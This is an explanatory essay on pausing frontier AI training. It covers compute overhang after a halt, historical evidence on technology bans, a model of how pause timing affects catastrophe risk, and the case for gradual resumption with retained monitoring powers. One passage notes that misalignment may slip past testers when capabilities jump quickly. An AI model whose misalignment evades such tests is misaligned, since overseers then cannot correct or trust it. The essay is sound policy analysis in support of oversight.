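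Suppose a company stops training for a year while its compute doubles every six months and its methods become three times as efficient. Its next run could use 4 × 3 = 12 times as much effective compute as its last. If it had also stopped research on methods, the increase would be fourfold, and if it had stopped adding chips as well, there would be no increase. Without the halt, the company might have reached the same level by then, but testers would have seen the models in between.

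If a halt stopped only large training runs, researchers would probably keep developing new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past algorithmic advances and checked how many would still have been possible under various limits on compute. It found that such limits alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

AI Impacts examined several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example of a technology leaping forward after a ban. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled when war began in 1939, then rose rapidly from 1963 after drivers put jet engines in cars. AI Impacts suggests that governments rarely lift bans completely, that investors and skilled workers leave a banned field, and that suppliers improve their products more slowly when a major customer stops buying.

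Those explanations fit a ban of many years better than a halt of a few months. Most researchers would stay during a short halt, and the company would probably keep buying chips. The lack of historical examples is therefore weak evidence against a jump after a short halt, which is the most likely kind.

In Gan's model, a pause can lower the risk of catastrophe even if capabilities jump afterward. A 12-month pause at the start of the 18-month dangerous period cuts the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if researchers learn nothing during it. The company waits while its models are still fairly safe, then uses its extra compute to pass through the most dangerous levels faster. A pause that starts after about the thirteenth month raises the risk, because people live with a much more dangerous model during the pause.

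The benefit of the early pause depends on Gan's acknowledged assumption that the danger of each advance depends on its size and not its speed. If faster progress leaves testers too little time to notice a problem, a jump could make things worse. This seems likely for misalignment, where tests are hard to interpret. Speed matters less for a software flaw that defenders have already repaired.

A developer can reduce the jump by resuming gradually. In the example, it could limit its first run to three times its previous effective compute and test the result before training a larger model. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof similarly prefers adjustable limits that keep development slow while safety work is most useful. The developer should also keep the monitoring and legal powers that made the halt possible, in case a later test fails. *The Closing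 Window* (2026) warns that governments could find it harder to restrain AI as hardware spreads and methods improve.

Gradual resumption uses up more of the leader's head start. If a follower has already caught up and won't slow down, the leader may have to choose between larger steps and falling behind. Larger steps may be acceptable for a hacking ability that defenders can already withstand. For automated research, the leader should first try to get the follower to accept the same limits and offer it the safety methods developed during the halt.
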